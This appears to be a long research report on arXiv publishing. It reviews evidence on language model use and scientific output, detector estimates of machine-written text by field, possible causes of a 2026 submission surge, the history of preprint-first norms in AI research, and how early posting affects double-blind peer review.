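Renault and colleagues also reran the arXiv analysis with flags unrelated to AI. Their replication of the original study gave an average rise of about 43%. Flagging abstracts that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave a rise of 45%, and random flags gave 35%. Applying the AI detector to 2020–2022, before ChatGPT existed, gave 12%. They concluded that a rise of this kind is not evidence that language models have an effect, but they did not rule one out.

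Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the bias is real but too small to explain their result. Its size depends on the share of papers flagged, and most of the random flags in the critique marked a larger share than the real detector did. When they set a random flag to the detector's rate, 14.7% of papers, the detector still showed a rise about 13% larger than the random flag did. With a stricter detector, which flagged 5.4% of papers, the gap was about 20%.

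Kusumegi and colleagues then tried designs in which the bias cannot arise or cancels out. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Their output rose by 17%, or 25% with the stricter detector, and there was almost no change when the same procedure was applied to data from before ChatGPT. This design has no control group, so the increase could include a general rise in submissions. In another, the comparison group included authors who adopted later, so the same bias affected both groups. The rise was about 7%, which the researchers regard as a lower bound.

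The original figure of 36% for arXiv is therefore probably too high, and 7% to 25% is more defensible. Even that range shows only an association, since a researcher with several papers to finish has more reason to try a language model, and the reply does not rule out that explanation.

An effect of this size is compatible with Contaldi's finding that chatbots had no visible effect on submissions outside CS. If a third of authors had adopted them by mid-2024 and each wrote 12% more, total submissions would be 4% higher. That increase would have built up gradually and become part of the 8% trend that Contaldi fitted. It is also far too small to double a field's output in a year. But Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before the AI agents of late 2025, and so can't show how those agents affected individual output.

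### How much of the text is machine-written?

The most detailed estimates by field for 2026 come from Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*. They sampled arXiv papers that contain proofs, took one proof and one ordinary prose passage from each, and ran a detector on the LaTeX source. In 2026 it flagged these shares as AI-generated:

| Field | Prose | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 42.5% | 37.3% |
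| Mathematics | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Other fields | 38.1% | 29.3% |

These figures apply only to theoretical work, because the sample excludes papers without proofs, such as a typical experimental machine learning paper. Mathematics started late but is catching up. Its share was near zero before 2023 and had reached 23.1% for prose and 17.6% for proofs by August 2026.

The detector misses machine-written text more often than it raises false alarms. On papers from 2018, 2019 and 2021, it wrongly flagged 0.008% of proofs and 0.003% of prose passages. At a looser setting, which allows ten times as many false alarms, it caught 94% of proofs and 96% of prose from the strongest language models in the test. It misses more at the stricter setting used for these estimates. When Huang and colleagues trained a smaller version without text from some models, its detection rate on those models fell by 11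 percentage points for proofs and 7 for prose. The shares in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, if "machine-written" includes text that a model has heavily edited.

Other detectors also find a high share in computer science, though their figures aren't comparable. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) ranks it first of four fields for 2023 to 2025. *MELD* (2026) reports that its detector flagged 47% of cs.AI text in January 2026 and 30% in June.

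That fall does not necessarily mean that authors were writing more for themselves, because detectors can quickly go out of date. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite abstracts published before ChatGPT, then ran the rewrites through Pangram, a commercial detector that journals and conferences use. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a more recent model from Meta.

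Such differences can badly distort an estimate. If Pangram flagged 10% of a set of abstracts, the true share would be about 11% if all the machine-written abstracts came from GPT-5, and about half if they all came from Muse-Glimmer. The false-alarm rate that companies like to advertise doesn't measure how much machine-written text a detector misses. When authors switch to a new model that the detector catches less often, the flagged share can fall while actual use rises.

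Even a perfect detector would identify only who wrote the words. An author may do the research alone and have a model write it up, or have an agent find a proof and then describe it in their own words. Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish text that a model had generated from text it had only polished. In recent arXiv papers, their detector labelled up to 31.1% of passages a month as generated and at most 1.1% as polished. They take this as a sign that authors now use models for more than polishing. However, they had not expected such a large gap, and real editing may differ from the examples they trained the detector on.

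### Did AI agents cause the surge?

The timing makes AI agents a plausible cause. The second break came two to four months after the releases of late 2025, among which Contaldi cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the search that found the break did not assume a date in advance. But anything else that changed in early 2026 would fit the timing equally well. arXiv tightened its endorsement rules that January, although that should have reduced submissions from newcomers. The share of mathematics papers with a single author fits the explanation less well, because it began to rise around September 2025. The plausible range for that date is July to November, so the rise probably started before most of the releases.

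Comparing fields helps rule out causes that would affect all of arXiv, such as a change in how it counts papers. Contaldi subtracts the excess in CS (5.5%) from the excess outside it (17.1%) and gets 11.6 percentage points. A clean control group would have had no access to AI agents, but computer scientists had full access, and their theoretical papers contain more machine-written text than those of any other group in Huang and colleagues' sample. The 11.6 points therefore measure how much more other fields accelerated than CS did, and could be well below the total effect of agents on submissions.

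Fields that use AI more have not consistently had larger surges in submissions. Mathematics has the largest excess but the lowest share of machine-written text. Contaldi also cites a survey of scientists' use of Claude Code, a programming agent, in which mathematicians had the lowest adoption rate by February 2026 and economists and other social scientists had the highest. Contaldi argues that the surge depends on whether a tool can do a field's central task. For example, an agent that can complete a proof may double a mathematician's output, but an agent that writes code can't build a particle detector. This explanation is reasonable, but Contaldi arrived at it after seeing which fields had grown, so it needs to be tested on new data.

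The shift to solo papers is harder to explain without agents. If mathematicians had simply begun posting more of their existing work, or splitting their results into smaller papers, there would be no obvious reason for the share of papers with one author to jump, especially in condensed matter and quantitative biology as well. An agent that does some of a co-author's work would have this effect. Contaldi's own single-author paper is an example. It took about 3.75 hours from the first question to a complete draft, and Contaldi estimates that the same analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

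AI agents are therefore the most likely main cause of the 2026 surge, but the evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has measured how many of the additional papers depend on them. Public records don't show which account submitted each paper or which tools its authors used. arXiv has the account data, which would at least show whether the additional mathematics papers come from newcomers or from established authors publishing more often.

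## Why do AI researchers post papers before peer review?

Researchers who post a paper on arXiv as soon as they finish it get readers and a public date months before a conference decides whether to accept it. Posting a paper before a conference or journal has accepted it, known as preprint-first, has become a norm in machine learning. Physicists brought the habit to arXiv, but computer scientists mostly ignored the server for years. They adopted it in large numbers only in the 2010s, when deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) began to advance faster than conferences could review papers.

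### From CoRR to ICLR

Computational linguists joined Ginsparg's server before the rest of computer science. Shieber (2022), in *Moderating principles*, recalled founding an archive for computation and language there around April 1994. The rest of the field followed in September 1998, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Los Alamos server and a network of university report collections opened the Computing Research Repository (CoRR), which became arXiv's computer science section.

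Computer scientists were slow to adopt arXiv. Halpern reported in *CoRR* that after an initial flurry, the repository received slightly under one paper a day, and that about half of its 1,800 papers came from the linguists' archive. A first submission could easily take 45 minutes, and authors complained bitterly about having to hand over their TeX source. Sutton and Gong (2017) report in *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science* that for the first decade, most preferred to put papers on their own websites.

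Publishers did little to stop computer scientists from posting preprints. Halpern checked with six large publishers, including ACM, IEEE and Elsevier, and all let authors post preprints on public repositories. In medicine and chemistry, by contrast, some publishers refused any paper that had already appeared on the web. Halpern thought such a ban was easier to enforce in a field with one or two dominant journals, which computer science did not have.

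Machine learning researchers were meanwhile fighting over access to papers. Their main journal, *Machine Learning*, charged institutions $1,050 a year. In 2000 Leslie Kaelbling of MIT founded a free competitor, the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), which promised reviews within six weeks and left copyright with authors. The next year forty editors of *Machine Learning* resigned in support of JMLR. In their letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated to the field in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they complained that the publisher made its money by restricting communication between authors and readers.

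JMLR reviews papers before publishing them, so it is not preprint-first, but it made free papers normal and let authors keep the right to post their own work. According to a Boston Globe report that JMLR reprints in its history, the older journal's publisher had barred authors from putting articles even on their personal web pages, and lifted the ban after the resignations. Researchers continued to expect free papers. When Nature's publisher planned a paywalled machine learning journal, thousands of researchers pledged not to submit to it, and their statement cited the 2001 resignations, as AI News' *AI researchers boycott science journal* (2018) reported.

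In his 2009 pamphlet *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued that selective conferences and double-blind review slowed progress. He proposed that authors post papers in an open repository before review, and that reviewing groups then compete to assess them in public. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio tried out much of this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which they created in 2012, as KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016) recounts.

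ICLR's instructions for its first meeting, in 2013, required authors to submit their paper to arXiv by 15 January, wait up to about 30 hours for it to appear, and then enter the link on OpenReview, a new website for public reviewing. Anonymous reviewers published their reports on the site, and anybody could comment under their own name. ICLR's *Call for Papers* allowed authors to submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but the reviews and the arXiv link stayed up. Submissions to ICLR grew from 67 in 2013 to 647 in 2017.

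In *A computational linguistic farce*, a 2017 post on the blog Earning My Turns, Google vice president Fernando Pereira estimated that the number of researchers and papers in natural language processing had roughly quadrupled since 2010. Conferences and journals overflowed, and researchers turned to arXiv "to plant ever more flags", as Pereira put it.

### What do authors gain by posting early?

Conferences are quicker than journals, but only for the papers they accept. Selective computer science conferences accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, and each rejection delays a paper by several months. Sutton and Gong call this cycle "conference ping-pong". A paper with a 25% chance of acceptance each time would have a 42% chance (0.75³) of three rejections in a row, which could easily delay it by a year. Good papers have better odds, although Sutton and Gong suspect that groundbreaking ones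 may do worse because reviewers find them harder to understand. Kyunghyun Cho, a deep learning researcher, wrote in 2016 that ideas often go stale during these rounds because conferences accept or reject papers with little room for revision. Posting on arXiv lets others use the work before a conference accepts it.

arXiv's date stamp is a second attraction when several groups are working on the same idea. Foster, Hearst and colleagues (2017), in *Report on ACL Survey on Preprint Publishing and Reviewing*, questioned 623 people, nearly all of them current or former members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for language research. Of the 134 who sometimes posted before acceptance, 80% wanted to publicise their work as soon as they thought it was ready. The other popular reason was to timestamp their ideas.

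This motive grows stronger as more groups post early, because waiting becomes riskier for their rivals. Cho noticed a flood of arXiv submissions a day or two after each conference deadline, many of them "half-baked", and blamed the fear of being scooped. In a discussion published by AIhub (2020), one participant remembered all the big laboratories posting papers on image captioning within a week of each other. Researchers in other fields also want to be first. ACS Axial's *Five key takeaways from the 2025 ChemRxiv community survey* reports that 60% of respondents, who were users of a chemistry preprint server, rated staking the first claim as very or extremely important.

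Students have an additional reason to post early. *Rebooting the CS Publication Process*, in Communications of the ACM, observes that top conferences can make or break a career. Someone looking for a job may not have time for two more rounds of review, and a preprint gives them something to show in the meantime. In the ACL survey, 56% of graduate students uploaded papers at least sometimes, compared with 36% of academic researchers and 45% of the other groups. Students were about a third of the respondents but two-thirds of those who always uploaded. The survey did not ask whether they were thinking of jobs, and they may just have picked up a newer habit. Not everyone who needs visibility posts early. Researchers who considered themselves little known were over-represented both among those who always uploaded and among those who never did, and only 34% of women uploaded at least sometimes,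 compared with 51% of men.

Free access matters to both readers and authors. For *To preprint or not to preprint*, Ni and Waltman (2024) surveyed researchers in all fields who had published in 2021 or early 2022. About half rated free reading as a very beneficial feature of preprints, more than for any other benefit, and nearly 45% said the same of faster communication. Only about a fifth thought preprints were very useful for showing progress to employers or funders, but more than half of the respondents had at least 15 years of research experience and so were seldom looking for a first job.

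For companies, a preprint is also publicity. They can time its release to suit a product or announcement and decide how much of the method to describe. The evidence that publicity drives early posting is mostly anecdotal. One researcher in the AIhub discussion had seen a press release about a preprint that peer reviewers later nearly rejected. By then, the researcher said, anyone working on the same problem had already lost the race.

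### How common is early posting?

Sutton and Gong searched arXiv for 82,427 papers published at 63 selective computer science conferences between 2007 and 2017. They started from published papers to separate the spread of arXiv from the growth of the field. They accepted a match if the titles were identical and the author lists shared at least one name. All 25 matches they checked by hand were correct, and they estimated that the method found 94% of the papers that were on arXiv.

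The share of papers on arXiv rose from under 1% in 2007 to 23% in 2017. At least at these conferences, much of the growth in arXiv submissions came from wider use of the site.

A paper on arXiv may not have been posted early, so Sutton and Gong also compared posting dates with the dates conferences announced their decisions. The table shows some of their results for papers accepted in 2017. The last column is the number posted early divided by the number on arXiv.

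| Conference | Field | On arXiv | On arXiv before the decision | Early share of arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML | Machine learning | 65% | 48% | 73% |
| STOC | Theory | 64% | 50% | 78% |
| ACL | Language | 46% | 9% | 20% |
| EMNLP | Language | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| KDD | Data mining | 25% | 17% | 66% |
| AAAI | AI in general | 25% | 12% | 50% |
| ICRA | Robotics | 15% | 11% | 72% |
| SIGGRAPH | Graphics | 9% | 0% | 0% |

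The language researchers used arXiv heavily but mostly waited for a conference's decision before posting. ACL's rules probably contributed, since in 2017 the conference rejected without review any paper with an undeclared preprint. ICML had allowed preprints for years, and nearly half of its accepted papers were public before the decision. Across the 17 conferences for which Sutton and Gong had such dates, about one in six accepted papers was posted before the decision. That figure overstates how common early posting was in computer science as a whole, because they looked only at conferences with at least ten papers on arXiv.

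The ACL survey, from the same summer, agrees fairly well with the count. Of the 290 respondents who used preprint servers, 28% usually posted before the decision, or 13% of everyone who answered. But in Cho's own poll in January 2016, about two-thirds said they posted their submissions. The participants were mostly people close to Cho who worked on deep learning or language, and Cho advised readers to treat the result with caution.

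All these figures date from before the recent boom, so they show how the norm took hold, not how common it is now. They also exclude rejected papers, because most conferences keep submissions confidential. Sutton and Gong's count therefore leaves out papers that were posted early but never accepted.

### How many preprints are later published?

In *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for published versions of 141,961 arXiv papers from 2008 to 2017 with a CS listing. arXiv's own records gave a journal, conference or publisher's identifier for 28.7%. Searching two publication databases for the same title and first author found another 37.0%. For the rest, they trained a language model to recognise papers whose titles had changed between preprint and publication, which added 11.4%. In total, about 77% had been published.

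That figure is uncertain. The model classified only 78% of its test pairs correctly, so the last 11 points could be quite inaccurate. Lin and colleagues also counted papers that had already been published when they were put on arXiv. The share for true preprints must therefore be lower, though they do not report it separately. On the other hand, papers published in venues that the databases don't cover count as unpublished.

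The share of preprints that were later published fell over the decade. Lin and colleagues note that the number of preprints grew faster than the number of published ones, but this only restates the fall. One likely cause is timing. They collected their data between July and October 2019, so a paper from late 2017 had had less than two years to get through review, and the newest papers were also the most numerous. Another possible cause is that a wider range of people had begun to post.

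They conclude that posting a preprint helps a paper get accepted, but their data cannot support this because they had no comparison group of manuscripts that were never posted to arXiv. The missing quarter also includes successful work, such as ADADELTA, a widely used method for training neural networks that Matthew Zeiler put on arXiv in 2012.

### How does AI differ from other fields?

High-energy physicists had been mailing each other preprints for decades before arXiv existed. High postage costs were a constant problem, according to *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021), and Ginsparg's server removed them. It made an existing custom cheaper, which helps to explain why the whole field moved to arXiv within a few years.

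Mathematicians took longer to adopt arXiv. Lin and colleagues cite a 2007 count by Davis and Fromerth, who found only 18.5% of 2,765 mathematics journal papers there. Mathematicians are now among the strongest supporters of preprints. Science|Business' *Support for non-peer reviewed scientific paper preprints is soaring* (2022) reported that 89% of them called preprints a valuable source in a 2021 survey by the publisher Elsevier, compared with 92% of physicists and 81% of computer scientists. But mathematicians have no equivalent of the ICML deadline, so they post each paper when it is ready.

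Preprint servers appeared in the life sciences only around 2013, and many researchers first used them during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they needed to share results quickly, according to *Life scientists' experience with posting preprints during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Biesenbender, Toepfer and Peters, 2024). Preprints avoid a longer delay there than in computer science. *Motivations, concerns and selection biases when posting preprints* (Fraser, Mayr and Peters, 2022) puts the average time for journal review and publication at 9 to 18 months, depending on the discipline. But a false claim about a treatment can hurt patients, so the medical server medRxiv screens submissions for possible harm to public health as well as for scope, a duty arXiv's moderators don't have with a paper on, say, image captioning.

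Ni and Waltman found that preprinting was most common in physics, astronomy, mathematics and computer science. In their earlier conference report, 18% of respondents in the United States, 21% in Europe and 11% in China, across all fields, had posted most or all of their papers as preprints. These numbers are probably too high, because fewer than 5% of the people invited in each region completed the survey, and those who like preprints had more reason to answer. The sample also came from Web of Science, which has historically covered computer science conferences poorly, so it may have missed many machine learning researchers.

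Most of the motives for posting early are common to several fields, but AI research moves unusually fast. Sutton and Gong wrote that by 2017, follow-up work sometimes appeared in the same conference session as the paper it built on, and nobody could keep up with deep learning without reading arXiv.

Shared deadlines add to the pressure to post early. Hundreds of groups finish their papers in the same week, and posting then takes almost no extra work. The programming languages conference PLDI asked authors to post well before its deadline so that a mass of announcements would not catch reviewers' attention. But deadlines aren't the only cause. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the share of papers posted before publication was 16 percentage points higher for journal papers than for conference papers, presumably because journal authors faced a longer wait.

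AI research also differs from physics in the role companies play. A university physicist who posts a preprint usually still wants a journal to accept it, because hiring committees consider journal publications. A company with a new model already has an audience and may not need a conference's approval, so it publishes some of its papers only as preprints.

### The argument between Goldberg and LeCun

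In June 2017 there was a public quarrel over these habits. In *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, Subramanian, Rajeswar and colleagues (2017) had tried to produce text with a generative adversarial network, a method that had worked well for images. It uses one neural network to make examples and a second that is trained to tell them from real ones. Several of the researchers belonged to MILA, a prominent laboratory in Montreal, and the preprint attracted attention on Twitter.

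Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, replied on the blogging site Medium with a 3,500-word attack. Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017) summarised the exchange. Goldberg's technical complaint was that the paper claimed to generate natural language but had tested its method partly on sentences from simple artificial grammars, and that some of the output it showcased was ungrammatical. Goldberg suggested that an honest title would have called the method "A Slightly Better Trick" for short sequences with small vocabularies.

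Goldberg was concerned about an unreviewed paper on arXiv because readers take work from a reputable laboratory seriously. Everyone who later worked on the problem would have to cite the paper, and its authors would get the credit for a problem they had not solved. Goldberg called this "flag-planting" and compared it to patent trolling, which abuses a patent system that is reasonable on the whole. The comparison implies that Goldberg did not want to abolish preprints.

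LeCun, by then director of AI research at Facebook, answered the next day, arguing that new methods often enter a field before their inventors have learned its standards and that communities need time to develop a common language. LeCun also defended arXiv as "simply much more efficient than the traditional model of publication". Clark (2017) sided with LeCun in *Issue 46* of the newsletter Import AI, reasoning that the community weeds out bad papers over time.

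Peer review probably would not have prevented the problem in this case, since a workshop on language processing published the paper under the same title two months later. Workshops tend to be less strict than main conferences, but Reiter (2017), in *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, saw major problems in deep learning papers at top venues too. Overselling is therefore only partly a preprint problem. Posting before review adds a period when a laboratory's name is the main evidence of a paper's quality and other researchers may already be building on the paper.

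Clark's answer depends on how many papers get the scrutiny Goldberg gave this one. In this case, public criticism worked faster than the workshop did, and anyone could read it. But it took a well-known specialist, an irritating title and a famous laboratory to prompt that criticism, and most preprints have none of these. François Chollet, a deep learning researcher at Google, said people post half-finished work to be first because the field rewards them for it.

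Goldberg's colleagues were wary of preprints too, but mostly because they were concerned about double-blind review. In the ACL survey that month, 65% considered double-blind review more important than the freedom to post preprints, and 9% thought the opposite. About 39% included a ban on posting before acceptance among the policies they wanted. Yet 69% thought it highly probable that preprint servers would become a permanent part of their field.

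Since then the dispute has been more about what conferences are for than whether to post. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio wrote that conferences used to speed up the exchange of ideas but that arXiv now does this much better. Bengio proposed that papers go first to a journal with a fast turnaround, and that each conference choose its programme from those the journal had accepted. A critic in the AIhub discussion also wanted a single system, in which either everyone posts on arXiv or formal publication becomes as open and fast as arXiv. This researcher argued that running both in parallel penalises people who wait for review while their competitors do not.

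## Does posting early weaken anonymous review?

Posting early weakens anonymity, but the best available estimate is that it only slightly affects which papers a conference accepts. Double-blind conferences keep authors' names off submissions, but the arXiv version of the same paper shows them. A reviewer who has seen the preprint, or who searches for its title, knows who wrote it. The harm depends on how often this happens and how much a famous name raises the score.

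### How much do names sway reviewers?

The best experiment on anonymous review in computer science was run at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. WSDM had always used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are but authors don't know who reviewed them. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the programme committee in half and showed the authors' names to only one half. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half. The experiment stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured their recommendations, not the final decisions.

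Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality. They then checked whether the reviewers who saw names favoured certain papers of equal quality, using a logistic model. With a single feature, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·q + β₂·w

Here p is the chance that a reviewer who sees the names recommends acceptance, and q is the blind score. The variable w is 1 if the paper has a given feature, such as a famous author, and 0 otherwise. The feature multiplies the odds of that recommendation by e^β₂.

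That multiplier was 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, 1.63 for those with a famous author and 1.58 for those from a top-50 university. "Famous" meant having at least 100 publications, three of them at earlier WSDM conferences. A paper of average quality with none of the features in the model had about a 14% chance of a positive recommendation. A famous author would raise that to 21%, and an author from one of the four companies would raise it to 25%. Papers with a female author had a multiplier of 0.78, which was not statistically significant alone, but combining it with results from earlier experiments showed a significant bias against women.

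Reviewers who saw names also bid to review fewer papers, about 20 on average compared with 25 for the others, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some of the difference in scores may therefore arise because the two halves of the committee chose different papers.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh raised a more serious objection in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019). The blind scores are a noisy measure of quality, since the correlation between two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper was only 0.38. If papers from top companies really are better on average, a noisy score captures only part of that difference, and the model attributes the rest to the company's name, even if every reviewer ignored it. In simulations with no bias, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time could give them half the time or more. Stelmakh and colleagues did not claim that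 the WSDM finding was false, but the true multipliers could well be lower.

A second source of evidence is ICLR, which switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) divided each year's papers into thirds by their authors' average citations. Scores for the most prestigious third fell between 2017 and 2018, while scores for the other two groups did not change significantly. Acceptance rates did not change significantly, probably because many of the prestigious papers were well above the acceptance threshold. *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (2020) also examined the switch and found that the gap in average ratings between affiliations shrank by 0.369 points on a scale of 1 to 10.

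Both ICLR studies compare one year with the next, so anything else that changed in 2018 could have contributed to the results. Sun and colleagues found no change when they assumed a linear relationship between prestige and scores, so their result depends on dividing the papers into groups. But the same comparison between 2018 and 2019, when the policy stayed the same, showed no drop. Together, the results from the two conferences make some bias towards well-known authors likely, though its size is uncertain.

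### How often do reviewers learn the names?

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously polled reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021, ICML (5,361 submissions) and the economics and computation conference EC (498 submissions). At ICML, 269 of 753 respondents (36%) said they had deliberately searched online for at least one of their assigned papers, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC. The question excluded papers they had found by accident, for example while looking for related work.

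These figures are shares of reviewers, not of reviews. A reviewer who looked up one paper out of six counts the same as one who looked up all six, so the share of reviews affected could be much lower. Many searches would also have found nothing, since only 36% of ICML submissions were on arXiv by the end of the review process. On the other hand, only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered the poll, and those who had searched had a reason not to admit it.

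Some reviewers don't need to search for a preprint because they have already seen it. Rastogi and colleagues also asked whether reviewers had seen particular preprints outside the review process. They had in 8.4% of 7,594 cases at ICML and 20.5% of 449 cases at EC. EC's community is smaller and more closely knit, which may explain the difference.

Reviewers were slightly more likely to have seen preprints from prestigious institutions. At ICML, they had seen those from the ten top-ranked institutions 10.9% of the time and the rest 7.2% of the time. At EC the figures were 21.9% and 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Authors from higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post before the end of review. Both effects expose reviewers to famous names more often than obscure ones, but both are weak.

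A reviewer may also guess the authors without a preprint. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), Le Goues, Brun and colleagues asked reviewers at three software and programming conferences to guess who wrote the papers they were reviewing. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on the topic guessed more often but were no more accurate.

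Language models could make it easier to guess who wrote an anonymous paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, one of them correct. The open model Qwen2.5-72B ranked the right person first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers. But the human result is a poor benchmark, because random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

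The model's success also depended on who the other four candidates were. When they worked on very similar problems, the model's shortlist had 2.78 names on average and included the true author about 51% of the time, less than the 56% expected from picking the same number of names at random. Real reviewers also rarely have a list of five names that is certain to contain the right one. Still, newer models are much stronger than the ones in the study, and one with web access could find the preprint.

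### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying the rate of exposure by the size of the bias gives a rough estimate of how much a preprint helps a famous author. This example is only illustrative, because it combines exposure at ICML with bias at WSDM.

Consider a paper by a famous author at a top-ten institution, with a preprint on arXiv. About 11% of its reviewers have already seen it. Suppose that 36% of the others search for it and that all of them find it. The share of reviewers who know the author is then

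0.11 + 0.89 × 0.36 = 0.43

This is probably too high, because a reviewer who searches for one paper doesn't necessarily search for all of them. If nobody searches, the share is 11%.

The WSDM multiplier for a famous author raises an average paper's chance of a positive recommendation from 14% to 21%, a gain of 7 percentage points. It raises a borderline paper's chance from 50% to 62%, a gain of 12 points. The table shows these gains multiplied by the two exposure rates.

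| Share of reviewers who know the author | Average paper | Borderline paper |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (nobody searches) | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 43% (many search) | 3.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 100% (single-blind review) | 7 points | 12 points |

In this example, the preprint gives the famous author an advantage of about 1 to 5 points per review over an unknown author with an equally good paper. Even with many reviewers searching, double-blind review removes more than half of the advantage the author would have under single-blind review. The preprint's effect is slightly smaller than the table suggests, because some reviewers would have guessed the author without it. The figures apply to single recommendations, and a conference bases each decision on several.

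### Does early posting improve a paper's chances?

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure directly how early posting affects acceptance. They used ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 because ICLR publishes its decisions on both accepted and rejected papers. They counted a paper as posted early if it was on arXiv before the deadline for reviews. Before adjusting for quality, these papers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

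This raw comparison is misleading because authors decide which papers to post early. A group that is confident in a paper may post it at once and hold back a weaker one until reviewers have commented on it. Papers posted early would then have a higher acceptance rate even if no reviewer looked at arXiv.

To make the comparison fairer, Elazar and colleagues matched each of 1,486 early papers with one that had not been posted early, using 18 characteristics, including topic, length, number of authors, authors' citation counts and the rank of their institutions. But within three years the early papers received about 2.13 times as many citations as their matches. This suggests that the early papers were better in ways the matching could not capture.

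Elazar and colleagues corrected for this with a negative control outcome, which is a result that depends on a paper's quality but that early posting should not affect. If early papers do better on that outcome too, the difference must come from quality, and one can subtract it from the difference in acceptance. Their control was whether a paper became highly cited within a fixed number of years. They started counting on the day the paper first appeared anywhere, so that early papers would not have a head start. In simplified form, the estimate is

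effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A₁ and A₀ are the shares of early papers and their matches that ICLR accepted, and C₁ and C₀ are the shares that became highly cited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ICLR accepted 40% of the early papers and 30% of their matches, and that 33% of the early papers and 25% of their matches became highly cited. The raw acceptance gap is 10 points, but the 8-point gap in citations would be the part due to quality, leaving an effect of 2 points.

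Elazar and colleagues made nine estimates, counting citations over one, two or three years and defining "highly cited" as the top half, quarter or tenth of papers. Seven of the nine effects were below 4 percentage points, and four were not statistically significant. The two estimates they trusted most, which used three years of citations and the top quarter or tenth, were −2.6 and +2.2 points, and neither was significant.

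The method may subtract too much. If early posting itself attracts citations, part of the citation gap is not due to quality. Acceptance may also bring citations. If it does, any real effect of early posting on acceptance would raise citations too, and the method would subtract part of that effect. The calculation also assumes that quality changes both shares by the same number of points. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check whether early posting affects citations, and they call for a randomised trial in which some authors post before review and others wait.

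They also found no significant evidence that early posting helps prestigious authors more than others. Before the citation adjustment, the estimated gain was 2.4 points for the ten top-ranked institutions, 12.1 for those ranked 11 to 100 and 12.2 for the rest. A bias towards famous institutions should produce the opposite pattern, but these estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. In Rastogi and colleagues' ICML data, prestige was also no more closely tied to acceptance when a preprint was available. The correlation between an institution's rank and acceptance was 0.11 for papers posted online and 0.16 for the others.

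More recent evidence from language research points the other way. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) analysed 1,923 reviews from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL's conferences. Papers from the 50 institutions with the most publications scored 3.47 out of 5 when the reviewer reported knowing the author and 3.21 otherwise. Papers from other institutions showed no significant difference.

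All of these reviews were of accepted papers, which Pranav and colleagues treat as a control for quality. But accepted papers range from borderline to outstanding, and reviewers may be more likely to recognise who wrote the outstanding ones, so quality could explain part of the 0.26-point gap. The preprint results are also less clearly confined to elite institutions. Papers from the top 50 scored 0.20 points higher if a preprint was available. The gap for institutions ranked 51 to 250 was larger, at 0.24 points, but not statistically significant.

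### What have conferences tried?

Some venues, such as the journal IEEE Communications Letters and the networking conference INFOCOM, don't allow authors to post a paper before acceptance, according to Rastogi and colleagues. At the other extreme, the American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because anonymity was so hard to maintain. AI conferences have mostly looked for something in between.

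ACL introduced an embargo, called an anonymity period, in 2018. It rejected a submission if its authors posted or updated a preprint under their own names between one month before the deadline and the decision. Anonymous preprints were exempt. Authors could post under their own names before that month began, but they had to declare the preprint and avoid publicising it further. According to ACL's *Submission, Review and Citation Policy*, the ban on updates was meant to stop authors from posting a placeholder to claim an idea and filling in the real paper later.

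The case for the embargo was that it would protect authors without a famous name or institution from reviewers' bias. It could also have eased the pressure to post first, since an author who waited would know that competitors submitting to the same conference were waiting too.

The policy hurt junior researchers most. For months, a student with one finished paper could not use it to attract collaborators or employers, and someone outside the conference could publish the same idea in the meantime. One early-career academic told Pranav and colleagues that the policy "slowed down the progress of junior researchers". A graduate student pointed out that well-resourced groups could get around the policy by finishing a paper a month early.

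Rastogi and colleagues' figures suggest that authors could easily have avoided an embargo of this kind at ICML, which had none. Of the 1,934 submissions on arXiv, 1,016 had appeared more than a month before the deadline, so an embargo on the final month would have left more than half of the preprints online. Reviewers had seen these earlier preprints in 8.6% of cases, compared with 8.1% for the later ones.

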